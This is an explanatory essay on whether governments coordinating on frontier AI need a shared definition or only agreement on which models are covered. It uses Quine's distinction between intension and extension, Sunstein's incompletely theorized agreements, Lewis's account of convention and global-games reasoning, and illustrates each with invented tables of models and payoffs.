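# Does coordination on frontier AI need a shared definition, or only agreement on which models are covered?

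## What does it mean to agree on which models are "frontier" without agreeing on the definition?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. The phrase moved from research into policy in July 2023 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*), when researchers published a paper on regulating "frontier AI" and, twenty days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Governments began using the word within months, and lawmakers and companies have since attached duties to it. A developer whose model counts as frontier may have to test it for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. Most of these duties don't apply to developers of other models.

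People define "frontier" differently. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on whether a model matches today's best, on capability and risk together, on the amount of computation used in training, and on mixtures of these. It adds that some people call the concept hype.

Differing definitions of "frontier" become a practical problem when two parties have to treat the same models alike. Suppose two governments promise each other that no company on their soil will release a frontier model before outside experts have tested it, but each decides in its own way which models are frontier. If both arrive at the same list, the promise works just as it would with a common definition. If one list is missing a model, a company in that country can release it untested. The other government will then think its partner has broken the promise, while the partner thinks it has kept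 it.

Most tests for whether a model is "frontier" use either a compute threshold or a capability threshold. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. A compute threshold covers every model trained with more than a stated number of FLOP, which existing laws set at 10^25 or 10^26. A capability threshold covers every model whose performance or dangerous abilities reach a stated level, such as a score on a test of hacking skill.

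FLOPS with a capital S usually means the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains, but *A Frugal AI Framework for India* uses FLOPS for the total number of operations.

Companies tend to use capability thresholds, while lawmakers tend to use compute. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each of which sets capability levels that trigger stronger security, with regulators' use of compute as a stand-in for capability. Compute thresholds can also be applied earlier, because a developer can estimate training compute for its own budget before training starts, but nobody can test a model until it exists, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

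### Rules and extensions

A party's *rule* is the condition by which it decides whether to cover a model, and the rule's *extension* is the set of models it picks out. Philosophers call the rule itself the *intension*. A standard example comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). The phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" mean different things, but they are, Quine writes, "perhaps alike in extension". If they are, one person counting animals with hearts and another counting animals with kidneys would get the same number, and neither would have reason to suspect that the other had different instructions.

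The match between "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" depends on facts about animals, not on what the phrases mean. Quine says it rests on "accidental matters of fact", and contrasts it with "bachelor" and "unmarried man", where one would expect the agreement to rest on meaning. The match in fact fails for insects, which have a heart of sorts but no kidneys.

Two rules about AI models can coincide in the same accidental way. Regulators use compute as a proxy for capability because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. While that remains true, a rule based on compute and a rule based on capability tests may well cover the same models, but nothing in either rule ensures that it will remain true.

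Quine also doubted that anyone could say clearly what sameness of meaning is, and he spends much of his paper attacking the idea. His doubt matters less here because two governments can compare their written rules and test procedures line by line, which nobody can do with meanings.

### An example with eight models

In this invented example, there are six models, P to U. Party A covers every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which is 10 in the table's units. Party B covers every model that scores 70 or more on a cyber test, regardless of compute.

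| Model | Training compute (units of 10^25 FLOP) | Cyber test score | Does A cover it? | Does B cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 88 | yes | yes |
| Q | 25 | 81 | yes | yes |
| R | 12 | 74 | yes | yes |
| S | 6 | 55 | no | no |
| T | 3 | 41 | no | no |
| U | 0.8 | 30 | no | no |

A verdict is one party's decision on whether a given model is covered. A and B reach the same verdict on all six models, though their rules share no terms. This is agreement in extension, at least for these six.

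The agreement is fairly loose. A could put its line anywhere from 6 units to just under 12, and B could put its pass mark anywhere from 56 to 74, without changing any of the six verdicts. Someone who saw only the verdicts would learn rather little about where either line is. The verdicts can match because the six models rank in the same order on both measures, so every compute line has some pass mark that produces the same list. The parties still have to choose a matching pair. If A drew its line at 10^25 FLOP, it would also cover S and T, and B would disagree about both.

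Two new models would make the parties disagree, even though neither has changed its rule. B covers V, which took only 7 units to train and scores 79, but A does not. A covers W, which took 15 units and scores 62, but B does not. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that better algorithms reduce the compute a capable model needs, so models like V can be expected as training methods improve. W might be a large model whose developer focused mostly on something other than code.

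A and B could fix this by changing their thresholds. If A lowered its line to 6.5 units and B lowered its pass mark to 60, both would cover only P, Q, R, V and W. If they instead raised the line to 20 units and the pass mark to 80, both would cover only P and Q. Either change would work for the eight existing models but wouldn't guarantee agreement on a ninth, so they might have to adjust again. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* in effect suggests doing this regularly, using capability tests to reset the compute line over time.

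### Four degrees of agreement

So "they agree on what a frontier model is" can mean at least four things. This grading extends Quine's distinction to rules about AI and is not standard.

Two parties may both use the word "frontier" but disagree on which models it covers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts models at the frontier of a specialised domain as frontier AI, along with agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help) and robots that run on such models. The Frontier Model Forum includes only general-purpose models that outperform every model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. A leading protein-design model would be frontier AI under the first definition but not the second. Parties also don't need to share the word to agree on which models are covered. The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models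 with systemic risk" and, as Rijo notes, does not use the word "frontier".

Two definitions may cover the same existing models and differ only on later ones, as A and B did once V and W appeared. The Forum's definition and the one in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) probably cover nearly the same existing models. The latter includes models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general benchmarks. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls the two definitions similar and names the inclusion of whole systems as the main difference. They also seem to differ because the Forum lets a model qualify through assessments of high-risk abilities alone. A general-purpose model with middling benchmark scores and outstanding results in virology would therefore meet the Forum's definition but not the other. Quine describes the general case, in which two definitions may serve equally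 well in the contexts that people care about "but diverge elsewhere".

Two rules agree in a much stronger sense if they would classify every model anyone could build the same way. Rules with different wording can still do this, as "solves at least 70 of the test's 100 tasks" and "fails no more than 30 of them" always cover the same models. A's and B's rules did not agree in this sense even when only the six models existed, because someone could have built V.

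Finally, the parties may adopt the same written rule. If the text also fixes how to measure and apply the rule (which operations count as training, which version of the test, how many attempts the model gets), it is a shared specification, and their verdicts should match. But if they share only a sentence about "the most capable general-purpose models" and each measures in its own way, they could disagree about R tomorrow, and would then have fewer matching verdicts than A and B had with unrelated rules. So not every one of the four degrees of agreement includes the ones below it.

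It also matters whether the parties know that their rules differ. If A and B have both published their rules, A can work out that B will cover V as soon as it learns V's score, and can raise the matter before B acts. If B has kept its rule private, A finds out only when B acts on V, and may well see that as bad faith. Before V appears, six matching verdicts out of six could mislead both parties into thinking they are applying the same rule.

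People can use the same term without noticing that they define it differently. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials from both sides, had experts compare European and American definitions for the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. The European definition of "adversarial machine learning" described an input designed to make a model err, while the American one dealt mainly with defence, including the practice of designing algorithms that resist such attacks. The experts' final definition combines the two, which is a bit awkward, but readers can now see the difference.

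"AI security" still means protection against cyber threats to some people and the national security implications of advanced AI to others, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so a judge may understand "frontier AI" differently from experts, according to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*. Sometimes one party cannot look up the other's rule. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs United States agencies to set their threshold with a classified test, and which models the resulting framework covers was still an open question in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

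### Two positions

One position is that governments only need to agree on which models count as frontier. The promise to test frontier models before release achieves its purpose if the right models are tested, whatever each government's reasons for listing them. Governments can then settle a dispute over a model like V when it comes up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes this side in general terms, saying that coordination "does not require identical regulation everywhere", though it does require attention to the gaps that cross-border development and use create. *Frontier AI Auditing* holds that the choice of threshold makes no significant difference to its basic proposal for audits. Quine's remark that extensional agreement is near enough to synonymy "for most purposes" suggests a similar view, but he was writing about language, not treaties.

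The other position is that the parties must share a definition, because a list can only name models that exist, and an agreement about frontier AI is largely about models that nobody has built yet. The most direct support comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey in which 58 percent of the legal and policy instruments impose provisions on general-purpose AI without defining it. A model whose training compute lies between the EU and South Korean thresholds falls into the EU's class but outside Korea's. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* concludes that tighter, internationally usable definitions would do more for convergence than any single further instrument. Bommasani and colleagues add that unless people largely agree on how to measure the quantity in a threshold, "progress in implementation may stall" while they argue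 about it. They are discussing stakeholders in a single policy, but two governments with separate laboratories would presumably have at least as much to argue about.

None of these works frames the matter as a choice between rules and extensions, so placing them on either side takes some interpretation. The Trade and Technology Council could go on either. Its *Joint TTC Roadmap* (2022) called shared terminologies, including words like "trustworthy" and "risk", "essential" for managing AI risk in an interoperable way. The word list that followed calls terminology "pivotal to cooperation", but it does not aim for total alignment and accepts that the two legal systems may sometimes need different definitions.

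Both positions are consistent with everything in the table of models. They differ over models V and W. The choice between them depends largely on how often such models appear and whether the parties can settle a case like V before the developer releases the model.

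## Can parties act together without sharing the rule behind their verdicts?

Judges on the same court often agree about who should win a case but disagree about why. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, argued that people in legal disputes try to reach agreements of this sort. They agree on a result and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, no more abstract than the case requires, and don't need to agree on any fundamental principle. When an abstraction divides them, they turn to something more particular.

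Suppose two officials have to decide whether outside experts should test model P, from the table of invented models, before its release. One thinks the state exists mainly to protect people's property, and worries about thieves. The other thinks mainly about rivalry between states, and worries about spies. They could agree that P's ability to break into an ordinary company's network is reason enough to test it, without settling the purpose of the state, which they could argue about for years. Sunstein regards such agreements as an important source of social stability and a way for people with very different convictions to show each other respect.

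Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, also describes another kind of incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on an abstract phrase, such as "freedom of speech" or "equality under the law", but disagree about much of what it requires. He considers these agreements crucial for writing a constitution, and agreements on particular doctrines and practices crucial for living under one.

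Governments can easily agree on a phrase in AI policy without agreeing on what it covers. Governments around the world want "AI sovereignty", for example, but Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026) argues that unclear definitions hinder progress on it. Similarly, two governments can both promise to test "frontier models" and still disagree about whether model V is one. A constitution can use open phrases because courts will later decide what they cover, and their rulings bind everyone. Governments that sign an AI accord usually have no court to settle what its phrases cover.

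The view that governments need only agree on a list of models is therefore better supported by agreement on particular outcomes, but even that supports it less than it first seems to. The two officials disagreed about the purpose of the state, but they shared a low-level explanation for their verdict, which was that P can break into company networks. Parties A and B share only the verdict, since one looks at compute and the other at a cyber score. Their agreement is thinner than the one Sunstein describes. The officials have some idea what to do with the next model that can break into networks, but A and B have no shared explanation to guide them when V appears.

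### From courts to AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, brought the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement into AI policy. They wrote about a split between scholars who study present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and scholars who study the more distant risks of very advanced AI. They suspect that people exaggerate the split, but argue that the two groups could work together even if it is deep. Such an agreement suits cases where a shared practical problem is urgent and the theoretical disagreement looks intractable, at least in the time available.

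Stix and Maas give the example of a norm that researchers should think about misuse before they publish. Some scholars would support it because criminals might exploit a new language model, and others because they fear the open development of much more advanced systems. Stix and Maas suggest that people with different concerns could also support the same rules on military AI, on disinformation, and on opaque systems that steer people's behaviour. They expect such rules to last longer, because the rules don't have to assume that AI will advance further and won't necessarily become obsolete if it does.

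Stix and Maas support their claim that a united front has more influence with three historical examples. A public quarrel over nanotechnology in 2003 may have reduced that field's political influence. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to set shared standards for recombinant DNA research had more success, as did the scientists who campaigned together against missile defences before the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. These cases were picked as illustrations, so they are fairly modest evidence, and Stix and Maas say only that the dynamics may well carry over to AI.

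A bigger problem with using their argument to defend a mere list of models is that the scholars in their example share a rule. Their example of a concrete policy is a certification scheme for AI products with "safety tests X, Y, Z". Scholars who support that scheme for different reasons still agree on the tests, so they disagree only about why the rule is a good one. A and B disagree about the rule itself. Parties may also be able to act together without sharing the rule, but Stix and Maas do not make that further claim. They were also writing about scholars, who can leave a joint campaign without breaking a treaty.

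Stix and Maas warn that such agreements may not last, because people who skip over their underlying disagreements may not know where their practical agreement stops or which future question will suddenly break it. A and B were in this position while only the six models existed. Stix and Maas call an incompletely theorized agreement a "stopgap" that gives people time for the deeper debate they will still need. It can also do harm by cutting that debate short. Two groups that rush into policy X may never have the conversation that would have led both to prefer policy Y.

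Stix and Maas also worry about sloppy drafting. A group might set out to agree on a certification scheme and end up with a statement that developers should ensure responsible AI development. They consider this the worst outcome, because people stop discussing their principles openly and get no usable policy in exchange. They recommend keeping the agreement close to concrete actions. For frontier models, that would presumably mean naming the models or the tests.

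### Ann's blue book

The lawyers' argument concerns people who reach the same verdict. In *Vagueness and utility*, the logician Rohit Parikh (1994) considered people whose verdicts differ slightly but who still benefit from a shared word. In his example, retold in van Deemter's *Vagueness Facilitates Search*, Ann asks Bob to find her topology book and tells him it is blue. Ann and Bob class slightly different books as blue, but the word can still save Bob a lot of time if the two sets overlap enough.

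The search time depends on the sizes of the sets. Suppose a library has 1,000 books. Ann and Bob each call 100 of them blue, and 80 books are on both lists. Ann's topology book is equally likely to be any of her 100. Bob searches the books he calls blue first, then the rest if he has to. As in van Deemter's calculation, he finds the book on average halfway through whichever group it is in.

| Situation | Chance | Books Bob checks on average |
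|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob both call the book blue | 80% | 50 |
| Only Ann calls it blue | 20% | 100 + 450 = 550 |
| Average over both | | 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 550 = 150 |
| Ann doesn't mention the colour | | 500 |

Ann's remark cuts Bob's checks from 500 to 150, or by 70 percent. If they had agreed perfectly about blue, he would have needed only 50. The mismatch triples his work, but the remark still saves him most of the checks that perfect agreement would have saved.

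The word remains useful with much less overlap than this. Let *n* be the number of books, *b* the number that Bob calls blue, and *p* the chance that he calls Ann's book blue. His average search is then

*p* × *b*/2 + (1 − *p*) × (*b* + (*n* − *b*)/2) = (*n* + *b* − *pn*)/2.

This is less than *n*/2, the average with no description, whenever *p* is greater than *b*/*n*. In the invented library, *b*/*n* is 10 percent. Ann's remark helps as long as Bob is more likely to call her book blue than to call a random book blue. This condition is easy to meet. With an overlap of only 20 books, he would check 450 on average, compared with 500 if she gave no description.

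But the average includes some bad cases. When only Ann calls the book blue, Bob checks 550 books and would have been better off if she had said nothing. Van Deemter gives the example of a theft in the Forbidden City. The thief is one of the emperor's 1,000 eunuchs, and a witness reports that he is tall. The emperor counts 500 of the eunuchs as tall. If the thief is among those 500, the emperor's men will search 250 people on average. If the witness had a looser idea of "tall" and the thief is not among the 500, they will search all 500 in vain and then another 250 on average. Without any description, they would have expected to search 500.

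Van Deemter's solution is for the emperor to allow for borderline cases. Suppose 100 eunuchs are definitely tall, 400 are doubtful, and the thief is equally likely to be in either group. If the searchers start with the definitely tall ones, they search 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (100 + 200) = 175 people on average. If they search the same 500 in random order, the average is about 250. Parikh hints at something similar, since Bob probably has a larger set of "bluish" books to try once the blue ones run out.

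Governments could do something like this with models. If A suspected that B used a different rule, A could check the models just below its own compute line as well as those above it. It would start with V, which is at 7 units against a line of 10.

### What parties gain by keeping their rules to themselves

The most obvious gain is speed, which is partly why Stix and Maas recommend incompletely theorized agreements. A and B could promise tomorrow to test P, Q and R. To agree on a rule, they would first have to choose between compute and capability, then settle the details of how to measure it.

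Governments that keep their rules private also avoid an argument about values. Stix and Maas compare their proposal with the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people with apparently inconsistent moral doctrines accept the same principles of justice. They note that others have proposed it as a basis for cooperation on AI between cultures. Avoiding that argument is an advantage, but governments can do so without keeping their rules private. The scholars who back one certification scheme for different reasons haven't resolved their disagreement about values either, and they share every test in the scheme.

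A stronger reason to keep the rule private is that publishing it could reveal secrets. For example, a government might use a hacking test that its intelligence agencies wrote. Publishing the tasks could reveal what those agencies know about other people's networks, and developers could train a model to do well or badly on them. The government can keep the tasks private and still announce that P needs extra security. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, predicts that some evaluations of frontier models will be classified, while scientists standardise others for open use. The drawback is that other governments can't check the verdict of a secret test.

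A scholar at Tsinghua University, writing in the Philippine Daily Inquirer, goes further and welcomes the differences. The scholar argues that a unified framework for AI risk is "neither achievable nor necessary", and that different models of governance should be judged by how well they work in practice. If A and B treat V differently, they might learn which rule works better, but they might learn it because V did some damage.

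None of these works measures the gains. Faster agreement seems the safest gain to claim, since negotiating a common rule adds to the list of things to agree on. It is harder to say whether the time saved matters much, because the parties may spend it later arguing over V.

### Have differing definitions held up international agreement?

Foreign Policy's *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (2026) argues that disagreement about what AI is has already done harm. Most countries have called for some kind of international engagement on AI, but little substantial action has followed. Commitments from the summit in India are voluntary, and enforcement of those from the Seoul summit has been shaky. The article accepts that rival interests and values play a part, but names the lack of an agreed meaning of AI as a core reason. Some people use the term for ChatGPT and similar language models,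 others for machines that exceed human abilities, and others for the ordinary machine learning that companies have used for years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare this to having only the word "vehicle" for cars, trucks and every other form of transport.

This evidence for a shared definition of "frontier" is weaker than it looks, because "AI" is a much broader term, and governments can write a rule about the most capable models without settling whether a spam filter is AI. Foreign Policy also treats the definitional problem as arguably less important than the disagreement about how fast and how far AI will change the world. A shared definition would not settle that disagreement. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a "nontrivial but modest" economic effect over decades, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to transform nearly every sector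 very quickly.

An incompletely theorized agreement might let Acemoglu and Amodei set aside their theoretical dispute over forecasts and agree on which models to test. But Stix and Maas say such agreements need an urgent practical problem, and people who expect modest effects over decades have less reason to see one. A government with that forecast might accept the same list of models as its partner and still refuse to spend much on testing them.

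Chatham House, a London research institute, instead attributes the lack of progress to differences in how seriously governments take the matter, how much money they commit and which trade-offs they will accept. The diplomats who would have to negotiate agreements remain largely unaware of AI's implications, and most international institutions are poorly equipped to enforce anything. If that is right, a shared definition would not remove the main obstacles. Both explanations are consistent with the lack of progress, so we can't tell from it which matters more.

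Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that effective international coordination requires a shared and scientifically rigorous understanding. This is a weaker requirement than a common definition, because two governments could share that understanding and still cover different models. For instance, both might accept the same evidence that V can write working attack software, while only one covers V.

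The best evidence that cooperation can begin without common terms is probably in the GCSP article, which first appeared in Forbes and does not necessarily represent the Centre's view. It argues that the major powers are starting to agree about the worst risks even as they compete over chips and write incompatible laws. The recurring worries are cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators can't control. The article says a Chinese regulator and an American legislator would both recognise the underlying concern, despite the different vocabulary. In May 2026 the American Treasury secretary said the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

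The agreement may be a bit less solid than the article suggests. It lists the four risks under a heading that describes them as undisputed, then calls the last one the most debated and difficult to define. Some of its evidence also comes from a Chinese laboratory and an Emirati company, G42, whose safety frameworks don't commit any government.

More importantly, agreeing on what to worry about is different from agreeing on which models to worry about. GCSP welcomes agreement across different vocabularies, but it calls the choice of systems "the harder task" and recommends a more uniform rule for it. It favours a band of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, together with capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art, and regular reviews as algorithms improve. It also suggests a standard definition of a critical safety incident.

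The international band would not be enough by itself, because two governments could both use it and still cover different models. A government that set its compute threshold at the bottom of the band would cover P, Q, R and W in the invented table. One that set its threshold at the top would cover none of them, because P, the largest, used only 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

### When the search is for a dangerous model

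Ann and Bob show that partly matching sets can be useful, but such sets may not be enough for a promise to test every frontier model before release. The two cases differ in several ways, and most of the differences make a partial match less likely to be enough for the promise.

Bob can easily correct his mistakes. If he takes down the wrong book, he looks at the title and puts it back. If the right book isn't among the ones he calls blue, he searches the rest, so at worst he checks all 1,000. A government, however, normally checks only the models on its list. A model that its rule misses goes on sale untested, and if the developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall every copy.

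Some invented figures show how much this changes the calculation. Suppose that 100 models ought to be tested, at $1 million each, and that a government's rule covers 80 of them, the same overlap as in the library. Suppose also that each untested model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage that a test would have prevented. The 20 missed models then carry an expected loss of $200 million. If the rule covered 99, the expected loss would fall to $10 million. The 80 percent overlap that saved Bob most of his work leaves this government with an expected loss twice the cost of testing all 100 models. The same overlap might be acceptable if the damage were less likely or less severe.

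Ann and Bob disagree about "blue", but they agree about which book Ann wants. Bob uses colour only to decide where to look first, and he recognises the right book by the title on its cover. Governments A and B have no equivalent of the title. Each uses its own rule both to choose where to look and to decide whether it has found a frontier model. If they used their different rules only to choose which models to send to the same laboratory, and then accepted that laboratory's results, they would be much closer to Ann and Bob.

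Ann and Bob both want the book found, and van Deemter is likewise interested mainly in cases where speaker and listener have no conflict. A government, however, may prefer a rule that happens to spare its own companies. Developers can also change their models in response to the rules, whereas no one changes the book to stop Bob from finding it. If one country covers models by compute and another by cyber score, a company that dislikes testing has a reason to build something like V in the first country and something like W in the second. Developers could therefore build more models that only one of the rules covers, and an overlap of 80 percent among today's models might shrink even if neither government changed its rule.

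A cautious government could reduce the misses by covering more models. Van Deemter considers the same move for the emperor, who could count more of the eunuchs as tall. The thief would then be less likely to fall outside the group, but the men would have more people to search. The emperor could remove the risk entirely only by calling everyone tall, which would make the witness's last words useless. For AI, the burden would fall largely on developers of weaker models, who would have to pay for tests that neither A nor B currently thinks they need. Still, an unnecessary test usually does far less harm than a missed dangerous model, so two governments with different rules have good reason to make both rules fairly broad.

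How much overlap the parties need thus depends on what they have promised to do. If A and B agree only to swap test results for any model that both have tested, they lose one report when a model is missing from one list, and they can start immediately with the rules they have. The same is probably true of joint research. A promise that no frontier model will reach the public untested requires much more overlap, because a single untested release would break it. To keep that promise with different rules, A and B would need to notice a model like V while its developer was still preparing the release, and each would need some idea of what the other's verdict would be.

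## Must each party know how the others will classify a model?

Two governments can classify a model the same way and still fail to act, because each fears that the other won't act. Suppose governments A and B both classify model P as a frontier model, and each could keep it off its own market until outside experts have tested it. If only one did this, its country would go without P for some months while companies in the other country got ahead, and hackers there could still use P to attack it. Both governments want the test, and each would gladly wait for it if it could count on the other to wait too. If neither can, P may go on sale untested in both countries.

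### Lewis on convention

The philosopher David Lewis studied problems of this kind in *Convention* (1969), including the example of a dropped phone call. If both people ring back at once, neither gets through, and if both wait, the call doesn't resume. When Lewis was growing up in Oberlin, the original caller rang back and the other person waited, according to Lepore and Stone's *David Lewis on Convention*. The opposite habit would have worked just as well. Each person's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do, and they can coordinate without doing the same thing.

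For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in how the members of a group behave in some recurring situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his definition in full. In any instance of the situation:

1. everyone conforms to the regularity;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
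4. everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
5. everyone would have the same preference about some alternative regularity, which nobody could follow at the same time as the first.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have attacked this requirement, which does seem to demand a lot of thinking. Semeijn's *Common ground* notes that people usually get no further than third- or fourth-order beliefs about each other, but quotes Lewis's reply that the chain is one of implications, "not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning".

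A could know what B will do in two ways. It might know case by case that B will cover P, Q and R but not S. Or it might know in general that B covers every model with a cyber score of 70 or more. Lewis borrowed medieval terms for this distinction, calling knowledge of each separate case knowledge *in sensu diviso* and knowledge of the generalisation knowledge *in sensu composito*.

Lewis seems to require only that each party know how the others will classify the model at hand. His wording leaves some doubt, because it includes "in any instance" in what the parties commonly know, which suggests they must know a generalisation. But a party conforms because of what it expects in the particular case, and A can expect B to cover P without being able to state B's rule.

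But knowing how someone classifies the cases so far doesn't settle how they will classify the next one. Jackman (1999), in *Convention and Language*, makes this objection to Lewis's account of how people share a language. He uses the philosopher Tyler Burge's example of Bert, who tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis only affects the joints, and Bert gives up the belief. Until then, the two could have agreed about every swollen knee they discussed, even though Bert expected the word to cover a different set of ailments. Likewise, A could predict B's verdicts on all six original models and still be wrong about V. Case-by-case knowledge is therefore enough for A to act on P today, but A has to learn separately how B will classify each new model.

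### How sure does a party have to be?

A small game shows how much confidence each government needs. The safeguard is delaying P's release until the tests are done. The numbers are invented and measure how good each outcome is for each government.

| | B applies the safeguard | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A applies the safeguard** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

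If A expects B to apply the safeguard, A does best to apply it too, since it gets 4 rather than 3. If A expects B to hold back, A does best to hold back, since it gets 2 rather than 0. So it is stable for both to apply the safeguard or for both to hold back, and both governments prefer the first outcome. Philosophers call this kind of game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all go after it, but can each catch a hare alone.

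Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will apply the safeguard. On average, A can expect

4*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p* if it applies the safeguard, and

3*p* + 2 × (1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* if it holds back.

Applying it is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, or when *p* is greater than two-thirds. A government that is 60 percent sure its partner will go ahead will therefore hold back, although it would prefer that both went ahead. B is in the same position, so both governments may hold back even though each is 60 percent sure of the other.

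The two-thirds threshold depends on the numbers in the table, mostly on how badly a government does when it acts alone. If a government acting alone got 1.5 instead of 0, it would need to be only one-third sure.

Lewis might not have counted "both apply the safeguard" as a convention. His fifth condition requires an alternative that people would also want everyone to follow. Holding back doesn't qualify, because a government that holds back would rather its partner applied the safeguard (a payoff of 3 instead of 2). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Seumas Miller raised this objection using the stag hunt. Miller thought hunting stag could obviously be a convention, so he concluded that Lewis was wrong to require an alternative. The label matters little for A and B, because their need for confidence in each other comes from the payoffs.

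### What a one-point difference can do

Adopting the same rule may not give A and B this confidence. Suppose both promise to apply the safeguard to every model that scores 70 or more on a cyber test. Each runs the test in its own laboratory. The two readings of a model always differ by exactly one point, and each laboratory is equally likely to get the higher one. Scores from 0 to 100 are all about equally common, and neither government sees the other's reading before it has to act.

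If B sticks to the rule, A's position near the line looks like this:

| A's reading | B's reading | Chance that B applies the safeguard | Value to A of applying it | Value to A of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 67 or 69 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 69 | 68 or 70 | 1/2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 70 | 69 or 71 | 1/2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 71 | 70 or 72 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

When A reads 70, the rule requires it to apply the safeguard, but A is only half sure that B's reading is on the same side of the line, and it needs to be two-thirds sure. So A doesn't apply the safeguard, and neither does B when it reads 70. Each can work this out about the other, so the line they follow in practice is now 71.

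But then a government that reads 71 is only half sure that the other will apply the safeguard, because the other's reading is either 70 or 72. It holds back too, and the line moves to 72. After 31 of these steps the line has passed 100, and neither government applies the safeguard to any model.

This happens even with a model that scores far above 70. If A reads 90, it knows that B has read at least 89, so both know that the model is well over the line. But if B read 89, it can't rule out that A read 88, and if A had read 88, it couldn't rule out that B read 87. The chain reaches 69, which is below the line, after 21 steps. So A and B both know that the model is over the line, and each knows that the other knows, but that fact never becomes common knowledge.

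The two governments could avoid this problem by applying the safeguard to every model, since each would then be certain that the other would do the same. That stops working if some models are so weak that safeguarding them would be a waste. Suppose each government would withhold the safeguard below a reading of 20, whatever the other did. At a reading of 20, there is a one-half chance that the other government has read 19 and will withhold it, so a government does better to withhold it at 20 as well. The same reasoning then applies at 21 and at every reading up to 100, so doubts about harmless models end up preventing cooperation on dangerous ones.

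### Where the argument comes from

Economists call games with slightly noisy private observations like these global games. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced them in 1993 and showed that, with two players and two actions, a little noise can eliminate one of two stable outcomes. In the remaining outcome, each player does what it would choose if it thought the other equally likely to take either action. With A's payoffs, that is holding back. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later used the same method to explain when speculators will attack a currency, which is profitable only if enough of them do it together.

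An older version of the argument uses messages instead of scores. In Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), two players face one of two coordination games, and only one of them learns which. Suppose A learns that V needs the safeguard. A's computer sends B a message, B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Each message has a 1 percent chance of failing.

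If A sends the first message and gets no reply, either its message was lost (a 1 percent chance) or B's confirmation was (99 percent times 1 percent, or 0.99 percent). The chance that B never heard about V is therefore 1/(1 + 0.99), or slightly over half. If B heard nothing, it probably assumes that V is harmless and holds back. A then thinks B is less than 50 percent likely to apply the safeguard, so A holds back too. B faces the same odds if it received the first message but gets no answer to its confirmation. The chance that the confirmation was lost is slightly over half, and if it was, A got no reply and holds back, so B does too. The same reasoning applies to every further message, which means the governments never apply the safeguard, even after 50 messages have gone through.

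Common knowledge thus differs a lot from almost-common knowledge, at least in theory. *Common Knowledge and State-Dependent Equilibria* (Dalkiran, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012) sets out exact conditions for state-dependent equilibria. A and B would be in one if they could reliably apply the safeguard to models above 70 and not to those below. Dalkiran and colleagues think the same link between common knowledge and coordination may explain why people use innuendo and why insignificant events sometimes trigger revolutions. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Common Knowledge* (2013) give the general lesson that players can act on a private signal only when it gives them the right beliefs about each other's beliefs.

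### Would governments really reason like this?

Coordination probably wouldn't unravel completely. Rubinstein himself calls his example paradoxical, and it is hard to picture a minister holding back after the fiftieth confirmation. The score argument depends on each government reasoning through dozens of steps and expecting its partner to do the same. If officials stop after three steps, the line moves from 70 to 73 and stays there, which is only a nuisance.

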